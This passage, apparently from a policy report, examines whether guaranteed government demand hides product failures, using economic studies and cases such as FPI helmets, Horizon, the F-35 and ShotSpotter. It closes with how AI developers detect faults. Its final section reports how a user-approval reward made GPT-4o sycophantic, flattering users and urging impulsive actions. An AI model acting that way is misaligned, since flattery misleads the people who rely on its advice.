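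A winner with its own factory can join the bidding to make the product. With three possible producers, the second-lowest cost averages 90, so the winner expects to get the product made for 90 instead of 100. If the government still pays 140, winning is worth 50 instead of 40, and both firms will work harder on their prototypes. If the government cuts the payment to 130, winning is still worth 40, so the firms work as hard as before and the government gets the same quality for 10 less.

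The bargain works only if preparing for production costs the firms a moderate amount. In this example, a third producer would earn 5 on average from the chance of having the lowest cost, so if preparation cost less than 5, the loser of the research contest would also enter the bidding, and the government could not recover the saving by cutting its payment to the winner. If preparation cost more than 15, even the winner would stay out.

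The model fits lunar landers better than software, because a software firm can make another copy at almost no cost. But adapting an AI system to an agency's records may be expensive, and a developer that can do this work itself has an advantage like the factory's.

The more important limit is that the model measures quality only when the government chooses the winning prototype. It has no later stage in which users find faults and the supplier decides whether to fix them. The model supports the claim that a promised order can pay for a better product at the start, but it does not predict how the supplier will treat the product once the order is secure.

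### Why the effect has weakened

US procurement reforms in the 1980s and 1990s pushed agencies towards competition and products already on the commercial market. Cioaca reports that the share of production spending awarded without competition fell from 57% in 1980 to 34% in 2020. Research contracts fell from 13% to 8% of all contract spending over the same period. A firm that does well in research is now less likely to get the production order automatically, so it has less reason to spend its own money on research. Firms that do no scientific research received 6% of contract dollars in 1980 and 42% in 2015.

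Cioaca suspects that separating research from production has also caused more projects to fail. The evidence is a rise in deobligations, cancellations of money an agency had already committed to a contract. They grew from 3% of contract dollars in 2001 to 5% in 2020, and their value increased faster in industries where agencies usually award production competitively. The explanation is plausible because a producer that did not do the research may struggle to use its results.

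But agencies also cancel leftover funds when a contract ends or their plans change. Competition may have made agencies quicker to end bad projects, because they had other suppliers. In that case, more cancellations would be a sign that agencies had begun to respond to failure in their purchasing.

### Government data as part of the payment

A government contract can also give a supplier data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied this benefit among Chinese facial-recognition software firms. Of the main studies of government suppliers, theirs is the closest to current AI procurement.

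Developers of facial-recognition software need a great many images of faces, preferably showing the same people from different angles. Private firms find these hard to collect, but the Chinese police have video from street cameras and may also have pictures labelled with names. A 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

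The firm that wins such a contract can use the images to train an algorithm that follows a face from one camera to the next, or matches it to a name in a database. It can then reuse the images or the algorithm in a commercial product, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store. If the law or the technology prevents it from reusing the images, it may still be able to reuse the algorithm.

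An engineer who is working on the police system cannot work on the shop's system at the same time, but the same data can serve both. Beraja and colleagues' model of the effect on commercial software amounts to this:

*effect of more government data = direct benefit of the data + better tools for handling data − staff and equipment moved to government work − private data that the firm no longer uses*

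The total could be positive or negative, so they had to measure it. They identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and matched them to a database of about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted the firms' products using the official register in which Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. They then used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer. It was right about 72% of the time in tests, so the division between government and commercial software is approximate.

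Firms that win police contracts tend to be older and better funded than those that win none. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared police contractors with one another. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then compared how much firms' output changed after a first police contract of each type.

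Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20% on their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 52%. The two groups' output did not clearly differ before the contracts, and adjusting for the firms' age, funding and earlier production barely changed the estimates. Firms also submitted lower bids for data-rich contracts, which suggests they saw the data as part of the payment.

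This is good evidence that a public contract can help an AI developer to build products for everyone. But training data are different from reports of a system's failures. Camera footage contains faces, and labelled pictures let a developer test whether its algorithm finds the right name, but neither records that the police later questioned the wrong person. Similarly, the supplier in the hypothetical benefits office could train its tool on all 52,000 claim files each year and still need the caseworkers' corrections and the appeal decisions to learn which summaries had misled someone.

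The Chinese firms were not yet sure of their sales, either. The study follows each firm from its first police contract, and Beraja and colleagues point out that later contracts depended on how well the firm performed.

### Firms that keep winning research awards

The US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme pays small firms for early research that might lead to a product. In its SBIR competitions, the US Air Force traditionally specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the results with those of the older "Conventional" competitions.

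Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the money available determined the score a firm needed to win. Firms just above and below that cutoff should be very similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

An Open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a Defense Department contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these, although they were about three times as large, at roughly $150,000. Their only clear effect was to make a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards.

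Some of this could be because Open competitions attracted younger firms. But the difference between the awards remained large among the 507 firms that applied to both kinds of competition, according to *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same researchers in Microeconomic Insights.

Critics call firms that live on repeated research awards "SBIR mills". In 2019 only about a quarter of the Defense Department's SBIR winners had gone three years without an award, compared with about half at the Energy Department. These firms must compete for each award, but they can become good at winning without ever supplying a useful product. The military cannot put SBIR-funded technology into use without a separate contract, so a firm that never gets one may keep winning research money without ever hearing from a user.

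Howell and colleagues treat later contracts outside SBIR as a sign that the military has adopted a firm's technology. This measure is imperfect because a later contract may involve a different technology. One firm, Aevum, won a $50,000 Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million contract to launch rockets that September. The Air Force was willing to buy from Aevum, but after two months it was too soon to tell whether the research had produced something that worked.

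Large defence contractors are more secure than these small firms. In 1976, the companies that became today's six largest contractors produced about 15% more innovations than similar firms outside defence. This measure counts patents and gives more weight to those that later patents cite. By 2019 the companies produced about 15% fewer, or 40% fewer if their citations of one another are excluded. Microeconomic Insights reports that they had not lost market share.

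This decline is consistent with secure sales making firms complacent, but the trend alone doesn't establish the cause. The contractors also merged with many competitors during those years, and military technology came to depend more on software from other industries. The share of production contracts awarded without competition also fell for much of the period. If guaranteed orders were the main cause of the decline, it should arguably have slowed as those orders became less common. Belenzon and Cioaca's results suggest that the large contractors may instead have done less research because it led less reliably to production orders.

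### Competing for a guarantee and holding one

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the firms in them were at different stages of winning government business.

| Study | Position of the firms | How the researchers isolated the cause | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The government was already a major customer | Bid protests | Less investment and slower sales growth |
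| Belenzon and Cioaca | They had research contracts and could hope for production orders | Changes in public budgets outside the firms' control | More research at the firms' own expense, but no clear rise in patents |
| Beraja and colleagues | They had just won a first police contract | Comparison of contracts with more and less data | More commercial and government software |
| Howell and colleagues | They were small and had not won an SBIR award before | Comparison of narrow winners and losers | Open awards led to more military sales, venture capital and patents; Conventional awards led to more SBIR awards |

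A firm has a strong reason to improve its product when a valuable order depends on how good it is. Suppose an AI supplier is bidding against one rival for a contract that would bring $300,000 in profit. Thorough testing would cost $20,000 and raise the supplier's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. That increase is worth $30,000 in expected profit, so the supplier pays for the tests.

After the supplier has won, the same amount of testing might raise its chance of renewal from 95% to 97%. If the next contract would bring the same profit, that increase is worth only $6,000, so the supplier does not test. A guarantee can therefore encourage effort before the award and discourage it afterwards. The second effect matters more for AI systems whose faults appear only in daily use.

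The firms also depended on the government to different degrees. Among the contractors in Belenzon and Cioaca's data, federal contracts averaged 3% of sales, and only 23 firms earned at least half of their revenue from the government, so most had other customers who could leave. Cohen and colleagues selected firms because the government was a major customer. Their sample is therefore closer to the kind of dependent supplier described in the argument about lost feedback.

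This explanation is an inference from separate studies. None of the four tests it directly by following the same firms from the competition into the years of assured sales to see whether their efforts declined. The results also differ by kind of firm and product, so the stage of the contract may not fully explain them.

### Research and reliability

A firm that invests heavily may still sell an unreliable product. Belenzon and Cioaca found the increase in scientific papers, which are usually far from anything a customer uses, but found no clear effect on patents, which are closer to a finished product. They suggest several possible reasons, including that contractors may keep inventions secret or have less need to exclude rivals when they expect an order without competition. Patents are therefore a doubtful measure of progress among the firms with the most secure sales.

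Investment, patents and software counts do not show whether a supplier found or repaired faults. The Chinese software register counts a new product as one release whether it is sound or badly flawed, and might not count a small update that prevented thousands of false matches. A developer could spend a year checking its system's mistakes, as its users needed, and still look idle in most of these datasets because it produced no patent or new product.

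Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017) came closer to measuring whether products work. They found that the IT projects federal agencies bought in the rush at the end of the budget year were of lower quality. Agencies rush because they may lose unspent money, so for a few weeks a supplier faces a buyer determined to buy something. That resembles a guaranteed sale, but the buyer's haste is at least as likely to explain the lower quality as any lack of effort by the supplier, because an agency with a week to choose a system has little time to specify what it needs or test what it is offered.

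Cioaca used the same year-end surge to study start-ups with government research contracts. The extra money generally helped them, and those that had been growing slowly gained the most. These results do not contradict those for the IT projects, because the contracts were different. But a year-end sale can evidently help a supplier even when the government gets a worse product, so a supplier's growth is a poor guide to the quality of what it sells.

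## Have captive government buyers kept paying for systems that were failing?

Economic data on suppliers seldom show whether a product works, but auditors, courts and public inquiries sometimes find out. They have traced faults from the people who first noticed them to the people who were paying for four products: the goods of a US prison manufacturer, the British Post Office's accounting software, the F-35 fighter jet and a system that listens for gunfire.

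### A supplier that agencies had to use

Federal Prison Industries (FPI) is a US government corporation that employs federal prisoners to make furniture, clothing, electronics and other goods. The government set it up in 1934 to give prisoners work, and the law required federal agencies to buy FPI products that met their needs and cost no more than the market price. An agency that preferred another supplier had to ask FPI for a waiver.

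The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, examined this arrangement in three reports, all with the main title *Federal Prison Industries* (1998). If a private supplier did poor work, an agency could end the contract and count the failure against the supplier when awarding later contracts. Most agencies could not refuse Federal Prison Industries (FPI) a contract because of its past performance, and they could cancel one only if FPI had agreed to a cancellation clause. A board made up of the President, the Attorney General and another senior official, or their representatives, could settle disputes, but GAO could not find any that had reached it since the 1930s.

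FPI was more flexible than the law required. In 1997 it approved waivers for about $251 million of products, or 83% of the value agencies requested, while its sales were $513 million. Nobody knows how many officials put up with a product because asking for a waiver was too much trouble. As early as 1985, GAO had looked into allegations that agencies were accepting overpriced and poor-quality goods for that reason.

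The evidence on price is mixed. GAO compared 20 FPI products with private equivalents and found that FPI charged the highest price for four and was near the top of the range for five more. The other 11 were priced lower in the range. The auditors had picked products with high sales, so the result may not hold for the whole catalogue.

Lateness was a clearer problem. FPI shipped 72% of its orders on time in 1996 and 76% in 1997, according to GAO's June 1998 report. In 1997 it was on time with 92% of orders from the federal courts but only 47% of those from the Department of Veterans Affairs. FPI didn't calculate these rates by customer, so its managers could not easily see how poorly it was serving the department.

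Even the overall on-time rates were probably too high. FPI counted an order as on time if it left the factory by the due date, even when the customer wanted it delivered by then. GAO checked 109 orders and found that more than half had a later due date in FPI's records than the customer had first requested. Some customers may have agreed to the change, but the records often did not show whether they had.

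There was even less information about quality. FPI's executives had told Congress that customers were highly satisfied, but GAO found that FPI had no data to prove or disprove this. FPI dealt with individual complaints but did not systematically collect customers' opinions. A purchasing official at a veterans' hospital in Dallas remembered chairs that routinely broke soon after they arrived and desks with peeling edges. The official thought the newer furniture was very durable, but still wanted Congress to end the requirement to buy from FPI so that it would have to become competitive in everything.

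FPI therefore improved some of its products while agencies still had to buy them. Its on-time rate also rose, to 89% by March 1998. By then, however, some members of Congress were questioning the duty to buy, and a review led by the Vice President had recommended abolishing it. Fear of losing its guaranteed sales may have led FPI to make improvements that its customers could not force.

Two decades later, agencies were mostly content. GAO's *Federal Prison Industries* (2020) covered 231 performance reports that agencies had filed since 2009. They rated FPI's quality as satisfactory or better in about 90% of the reports, and its delivery in about 80%. FPI also reported good scores from its own customer survey, but it could not give GAO the underlying data and estimated that very few customers had replied.

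### The helmets

FPI's most serious known failure involved combat helmets, which users could not safely test for themselves. Its factory in Beaumont, Texas, made 126,052 of them for the US military between 2006 and 2009. The *Report of Investigation* (2016) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) describes workers prying finished shells apart, adding scraps and dust of the bulletproof fibre Kevlar, and pressing the shells back together. The factory also sold the military 43 helmets it had previously rejected.

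The contract included an acceptance test. A government inspector was supposed to choose helmets at random from each finished batch, send them for testing, and then sign the form that led to payment. Instead, factory staff chose the samples. In October 2007 the Defense Department e-mailed the factory, the main contractor and the inspection agency to say that this was forbidden, but the practice continued. One inspector admitted that he had been absent at least four times when he should have chosen the samples. Another said he had inspected helmets in Beaumont on a day when, according to his vehicle log, he was in Houston.

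Prisoners, factory staff and at least some inspectors therefore knew that something was wrong, but the inspection form did not record it. Everyone who received the helmets after inspection, including the soldiers, had a signed document stating that the helmets had passed. The factory passed the acceptance test because it controlled what the inspectors saw.

Two whistleblowers employed by FPI exposed the problem, according to DOJ OIG. In 2010 investigators took 300 helmets from a military warehouse for testing, and none of the four batches met the ballistic standard. The military recalled every helmet of this type that the factory had made. Investigators found no deaths or injuries caused by the helmets.

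FPI made the helmets as a subcontractor for ArmorSource, a private company that was one of four suppliers the military had chosen, so the duty to buy from FPI was not the direct reason for this purchase. Having several suppliers also made the recall easier. The Army told Congress that the first 44,000 helmets it withdrew were about 4% of those it had issued and that it had enough from other manufacturers to replace them.

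Payment changed only after the investigation began. According to DOJ OIG's *Findings of Fraud and Other Irregularities Related to the Manufacture and Sale* (2016), ArmorSource had received more than $30 million for the helmets and later paid $3 million, a sum based on what it could afford, to settle the government's claims. Under its own contract, FPI had also delivered 3,000 Marine Corps-model helmets to the Defense Department, which never paid for them. FPI closed the factory, and prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

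### When agencies could choose

In 2001 Congress began to loosen the duty to buy from Federal Prison Industries (FPI). The Defense Department, and later civilian agencies, could hold an open competition if an FPI product compared badly on price, quality or delivery. From 2008 the Defense Department also had to hold one for any product type where FPI had more than 5% of the military market.

The earlier changes hurt office furniture sales the most. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Management of Federal Prison Industries and Efforts to Create* (2013) found that these sales fell 44% between 2002 and 2007. FPI's total sales rose by about a quarter in the same years, largely because of military orders for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Many furniture customers had evidently been buying from FPI only because they had to.

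Other products did not follow the same pattern. In the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Prison Industries*, an analysis of two decades of sales, FPI's share of the military market for curtains and awnings grew after competition began. Between 2008 and 2013, the Defense Department's spending on the kinds of goods FPI sold fell by 64%, but its purchases from FPI fell by only 31%. The analysis could not separate the effect of the new rules from that of smaller budgets. The duty to buy from FPI seems to have hidden a good deal of dissatisfaction with furniture and much less with some other goods, though agencies may also have left because they found lower prices.

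### Horizon

The state-owned British Post Office could not run its branches without its accounting system, Horizon, although no law required it to keep the system. Horizon was built by ICL, a computer company that the Japanese firm Fujitsu owned and later renamed after itself. The Post Office began installing it in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. If Horizon showed £5,000 more than there was in the till, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference.

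Soon after Horizon arrived, some sub-postmasters reported shortfalls they could not explain. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, began reporting them in 2000, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. The Post Office could prosecute people itself, and it relied on Horizon's figures as evidence. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and 50 to 60 were not convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*.

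A sub-postmaster who reported a shortfall was also reporting missing money, so the complaint could become evidence against them. Some covered the shortfalls from their savings and said nothing, which made the system look more accurate than it was.

Fujitsu, the supplier, did hear about faults. Its support staff kept records of known errors, which became important evidence when 555 claimants, most of them former sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, has since found that managers at both organisations knew the system was flawed, City AM reported. Information about the faults reached the engineers but not the courts, and the Post Office and Fujitsu both had reasons to withhold it.

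The Post Office kept extending Fujitsu's contract. It hired IBM to build a replacement in the mid-2010s, then abandoned the attempt and stayed with Fujitsu. After the 2019 ruling it knew about the faults, but it signed further extensions because the cost of switching was still too high and it had nothing else that could run more than 11,000 branches.

ICL's history as a favoured national supplier explains at most part of the Horizon case. The British government helped to create the company in 1968 and for about 12 years gave it preference when buying large computers. That policy had ended long before 1996, when ICL won the contract for what became Horizon against other bidders. A weaker preference may have influenced the government in 1999, when it dropped a large part of the project, a payment card for benefits, after long delays but kept the rest. Officials had discussed the harm that full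 cancellation might do to ICL and to Fujitsu's investment in Britain. Governments rescue firms out of similar concerns, but this was only one of several reasons to continue.

The scandal was exposed mainly by the people who had been accused. They found one another, and the trade magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009, ten years before the ruling. The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. That volume covers compensation and the human impact of the scandal, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The other five volumes were still unfinished in July 2026, according to BTW Media's *Fujitsu, Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal*, so the inquiry's findings on Fujitsu's responsibility are not yet complete.

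The public has paid for the failure so far. Compensation had reached about £1.63 billion by June 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026), a summary of a parliamentary committee's March 2026 report, noted that Fujitsu had contributed nothing. The company may yet pay a large share. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that Fujitsu is losing both government and private customers. Damage to its reputation has begun to hurt its business, more than 20 years after the first complaints.

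### The F-35

The F-35's faults are public because GAO reports on them to Congress every year. Lockheed Martin builds the jet for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. The United States plans to buy almost 2,500 and has no similar aircraft to buy instead.

The F-35's recent trouble concerns Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software that the jet needs for its next weapons and sensors. The software was unstable and a new central processor arrived late. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets. It resumed a year later with what Defense One (2025) called a "truncated" version of the package.

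The Pentagon accepted F-35s that were not yet ready for combat. Otherwise, more than 100 jets worth about $9 billion might have stayed parked at the factory, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025). Refusing the jets had been a credible threat for a few months, but it became more expensive with every jet that left the production line.

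The Pentagon withheld about $5 million a jet, according to press reports at the time. GAO expected the first combat-capable jets with the new package in 2026, three years late. Lockheed told Defense One that it had completed all the hardware and software that supported the contract. These statements could both be true if the contract didn't require combat-capable jets.

Lockheed's deliveries fell further behind schedule even though it had a financial incentive to deliver on time. GAO found in September 2025 that all 110 jets Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, and that the average delay had risen from 61 days to 238. In recent years the programme had paid its contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery. According to GAO, quoted in The Edge Singapore, Lockheed could deliver a jet up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

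A jet 238 days late would have earned nothing under that rule, so the fees probably went mostly to earlier or less delayed deliveries. They were still a weak incentive, since a supplier that earns a bonus despite a two-month delay can come to treat that delay as normal. Task & Purpose quoted GAO's judgment that the fees had "largely been ineffective". TechRadar's *800 F-35 airplane fleet struggles to justify its USD1.6 trillion price tag* reported a more recent GAO finding that only 25% of the fleet was fully mission capable, meaning able to carry out all its assigned missions.

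This is good evidence that a captive buyer may keep paying for a product it knows is unfinished. Because the supplier, the buyer and the newspapers all knew it was unfinished, this is not evidence that feedback was lost.

### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter is the closest of the four to an AI product. Microphones on buildings and street lights pick up loud noises, software classifies them as gunfire or something else, such as fireworks, and reviewers at SoundThinking, the company behind it, check the result before the police get an alert. The company has said that more than 150 US cities use it. No law requires them to, and they can stop fairly easily because their police can go back to relying on emergency calls. ShotSpotter therefore roughly shows what happens when a government buyer is free to leave.

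The auditors had to decide what counts as a correct alert. Chicago's inspector general counted just over 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 in which the sound was "confirmed" as a probable gunshot. Police found evidence of a gun crime in about 4,500 of those cases, or 9%, according to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*.

New York City's comptroller, its chief financial officer, examined several months of alerts from 2022 and 2023. According to Smart Cities Dive, 20% of alerts matched confirmed shootings in the best month, and only 13% of 940 alerts did in June 2023. A shooting counted as confirmed if officers had found evidence of it.

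An unconfirmed alert can still be correct, because someone may fire into the air, pick up the cartridge cases and leave before the police arrive. These percentages are therefore a lower limit on the system's accuracy. The police can't easily find the true figure, so accuracy is partly a credence quality even for officers who go to the scene.

The New York City Comptroller's audit of the police department's oversight of its ShotSpotter agreement found that the company usually met its contract targets, but that these were mainly about avoiding missed shootings. Suppose 100 shootings take place and a system detects 95 of them, but also sends 900 alerts for fireworks and car engines. It has missed only 5% of the shootings, which would satisfy a contract that allowed 10%, yet fewer than one in ten of its alerts is correct. Such a contract gives the supplier an incentive to send an alert when in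 doubt.

SoundThinking rejected the criticism, saying that the New York police had disproved the comptroller's figures and that its contracts with the city contained strict standards and penalties for poor performance. The comptroller's complaint was narrower, that there was no penalty for false alerts, and a contract can penalize missed shootings severely without penalizing false alerts.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* pointed out that Chicago's inspector general had asked for better data to assess the system's value. The company also wanted more attention to the alerts that led police to evidence or a wounded person. That is reasonable, because saving a few lives could justify many wasted trips. But the police had not kept the records needed to judge this, and the inspector general criticised them for it.

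Chicago extended its three-year, $33 million ShotSpotter contract to 2023 shortly before the inspector general's report came out, according to Reason's *Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes*. The city switched the system off in September 2024, under a mayor who had promised to end the contract. Atlanta and Portland, Oregon, also decided against the technology.

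New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, recommended that the police not renew their contract for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, in December 2024 without a thorough evaluation. The police replied that an evaluation was "not feasible" before the renewal (New York City Comptroller, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations Where No Confirmed Shooting Occurred*). They later signed a renewal at a higher price. Lander refused to register it because, in his view, it ran longer than the city's rules allowed and lacked the required legal approvals (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*).

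New York's police were not strictly captive buyers. They renewed their contract because they valued the system, perhaps rightly. But the contract did not require measuring how often alerts were correct, even though officers collected some of the evidence for this on every call.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What held the buyer | Where the information stopped | What happened to payment | What exposed the fault |
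|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI's ordinary goods | Legal duty to buy | FPI did not collect or analyse it | Furniture sales fell once agencies could choose | Congress and its auditors |
| FPI's helmets | Little, since there were other suppliers | False inspection forms | Stopped after the investigation began | Two employees |
| Horizon | No working replacement | The Post Office and Fujitsu | Contract extended repeatedly | Sub-postmasters, journalists and a lawsuit |
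| F-35 | No similar aircraft | It did not stop | Some money held back, but bonuses paid despite delays | Regular public audits |
| ShotSpotter | Police support for the system | Police records that the contract did not use | Ended in Chicago, renewed by New York's police | City auditors |

Someone close to the product usually knew about the fault early, but the information stopped with people for whom passing it on would have been damaging or inconvenient. Acting honestly would have required an inspector to drive to Beaumont and reject a batch, and the Post Office to reopen its own prosecutions. Only FPI's ordinary goods fit the idea of a supplier that didn't know how its customers were faring because it had no need to ask. Horizon and the F-35 fit an account in which the supplier knows about the faults and the buyer pays anyway.

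Access to another supplier seems to have mattered more than knowledge of the failures. The Army could replace its helmets within months of learning that they were unsafe, while the Post Office kept Horizon for years after a court had exposed its faults. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a helmet is much easier to replace than an accounting system.

These cases can't give a failure rate, since all four products attracted attention because something had gone wrong. Suppose a government has 1,000 contracts with captive buyers and 9,000 without, and 5% of each kind fail. The captive contracts would produce 50 failures to write about, even though captivity had made no difference. Case studies also understate the problem in one way, because they leave out failures that nobody discovers, which matter most to the argument about lost feedback.

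Private companies also persist with bad software. The German supermarket chain Lidl spent seven years and a reported €500 million on a new stock-management system before abandoning it in 2018. Companies seldom publish such failures, while government auditors routinely report on those in the public sector, so the public sector may look worse than it is.

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) is the best-known attempt at a broader comparison. It studied 1,471 large IT projects and found that a sixth of them cost, on average, about three times their budgets. It found little difference between public and private projects, which is a reason not to blame government purchasing for every failed system. But it isn't a direct test, because only about 8% of the projects were private. It also measured budgets and schedules, not how long buyers kept using software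 that gave wrong answers.

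## How do AI developers find out that their systems are failing?

Guaranteed demand hides failures only if customers who are free to leave would have revealed them. AI developers have millions of such customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of serious faults that reached the public. Complaints helped the two companies find most of these faults, though they sometimes took weeks to make sense of the complaints. In one case, users' approval had helped cause the fault.

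### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain, correctly, that the answers were getting worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three unrelated bugs in the systems that run the models. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers. The second, a wrong setting, corrupted some of the output. The third, in a compiler that translates code for a particular chip, made the system choose poorer output more often than it should have.

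The routing bug began on August 5 and at first affected a small percentage of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It got worse from August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of that model's requests. The other two bugs began in the last week of August and lasted between one and two weeks. On September 9, five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic described two of the bugs in the log and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped isolate them.

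At first the complaints looked like normal variation. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and some users are dissatisfied every day. Suppose a developer handles a million conversations a day and usually gets between 900 and 1,100 complaints about quality. If a bug spoils 1% of the conversations and one in 200 of the people affected complains, that adds 50 complaints, too few to stand out. If the bug spreads to 16% of conversations, it adds 800, which pushes the total well above the usual range.

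The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks did not catch the bugs in Claude right away and that Anthropic identified them only after numerous reports from users. Those reports showed that something was wrong but didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware.

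Better testing might have made some of those reports unnecessary. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test their models, and better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing users' privacy. A developer that restricts its engineers' access to private conversations depends more on users to volunteer examples.

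### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. An agent carries out a task in many steps, in this case by editing and running code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the history of each change.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning its model did by default before answering. Users had complained that long reasoning made the program seem to freeze, and in Anthropic's tests the reduced setting lowered quality only slightly. Users soon reported that the program felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default.

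The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

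On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem. The company then ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Three faults in an Anthropic tool lasted 34, 15 and four days. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. The March 26 bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

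Anthropic wrote that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". This credit to users is more believable because Anthropic admitted in the same account that its own testing had failed, although a company has an obvious reason to thank customers it has disappointed. Anthropic found the cause of the April 16 fault through evaluations, but it ran them during an investigation prompted by complaints.

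This is good evidence for the value of what Hirschman called voice, but weaker evidence for the value of exit. A customer who could not leave could have sent the same report, and Anthropic's account does not mention lost customers. Fear of losing customers may still have made Anthropic investigate harder, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits as compensation.

Claude Code's customers were also unusually good at noticing faults. A programmer can often tell within minutes whether code runs, and can send the developer the exact steps that made it fail. Most readers of a summary cannot send a comparable report, because its accuracy is a credence quality, one they cannot judge even after reading it. Complaints from one group of customers also do not necessarily protect another. The 2026 faults did not affect companies that connected their own software directly to Claude, and a fault in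 a version made for one agency might likewise never affect private users.

Some complaints don't lead to a clear fault. When users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, said that it had got worse, Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reported that his team had found no single large cause, only smaller problems and gradual shifts in the tool's behaviour. Users can also notice a real problem but describe it in a way that doesn't identify the cause. After users complained that an OpenAI model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains, the company looked for verbal tics and found that the model was overusing metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for these metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality.

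### How approval made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

To make such an update, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI's scoring system rates the answers, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down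 buttons in ChatGPT.

In a hypothetical example of the effect of adding a new signal, a man asks whether he should put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer that warns him of the risk scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer that praises his courage scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
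|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

With these scores, the flattering answer wins once approval counts for more than about 29% of the total. Training then makes similar answers more likely, and after many such prompts the model has a general habit of agreeing, even if nobody at the company intended it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. It thought users' ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the problem.

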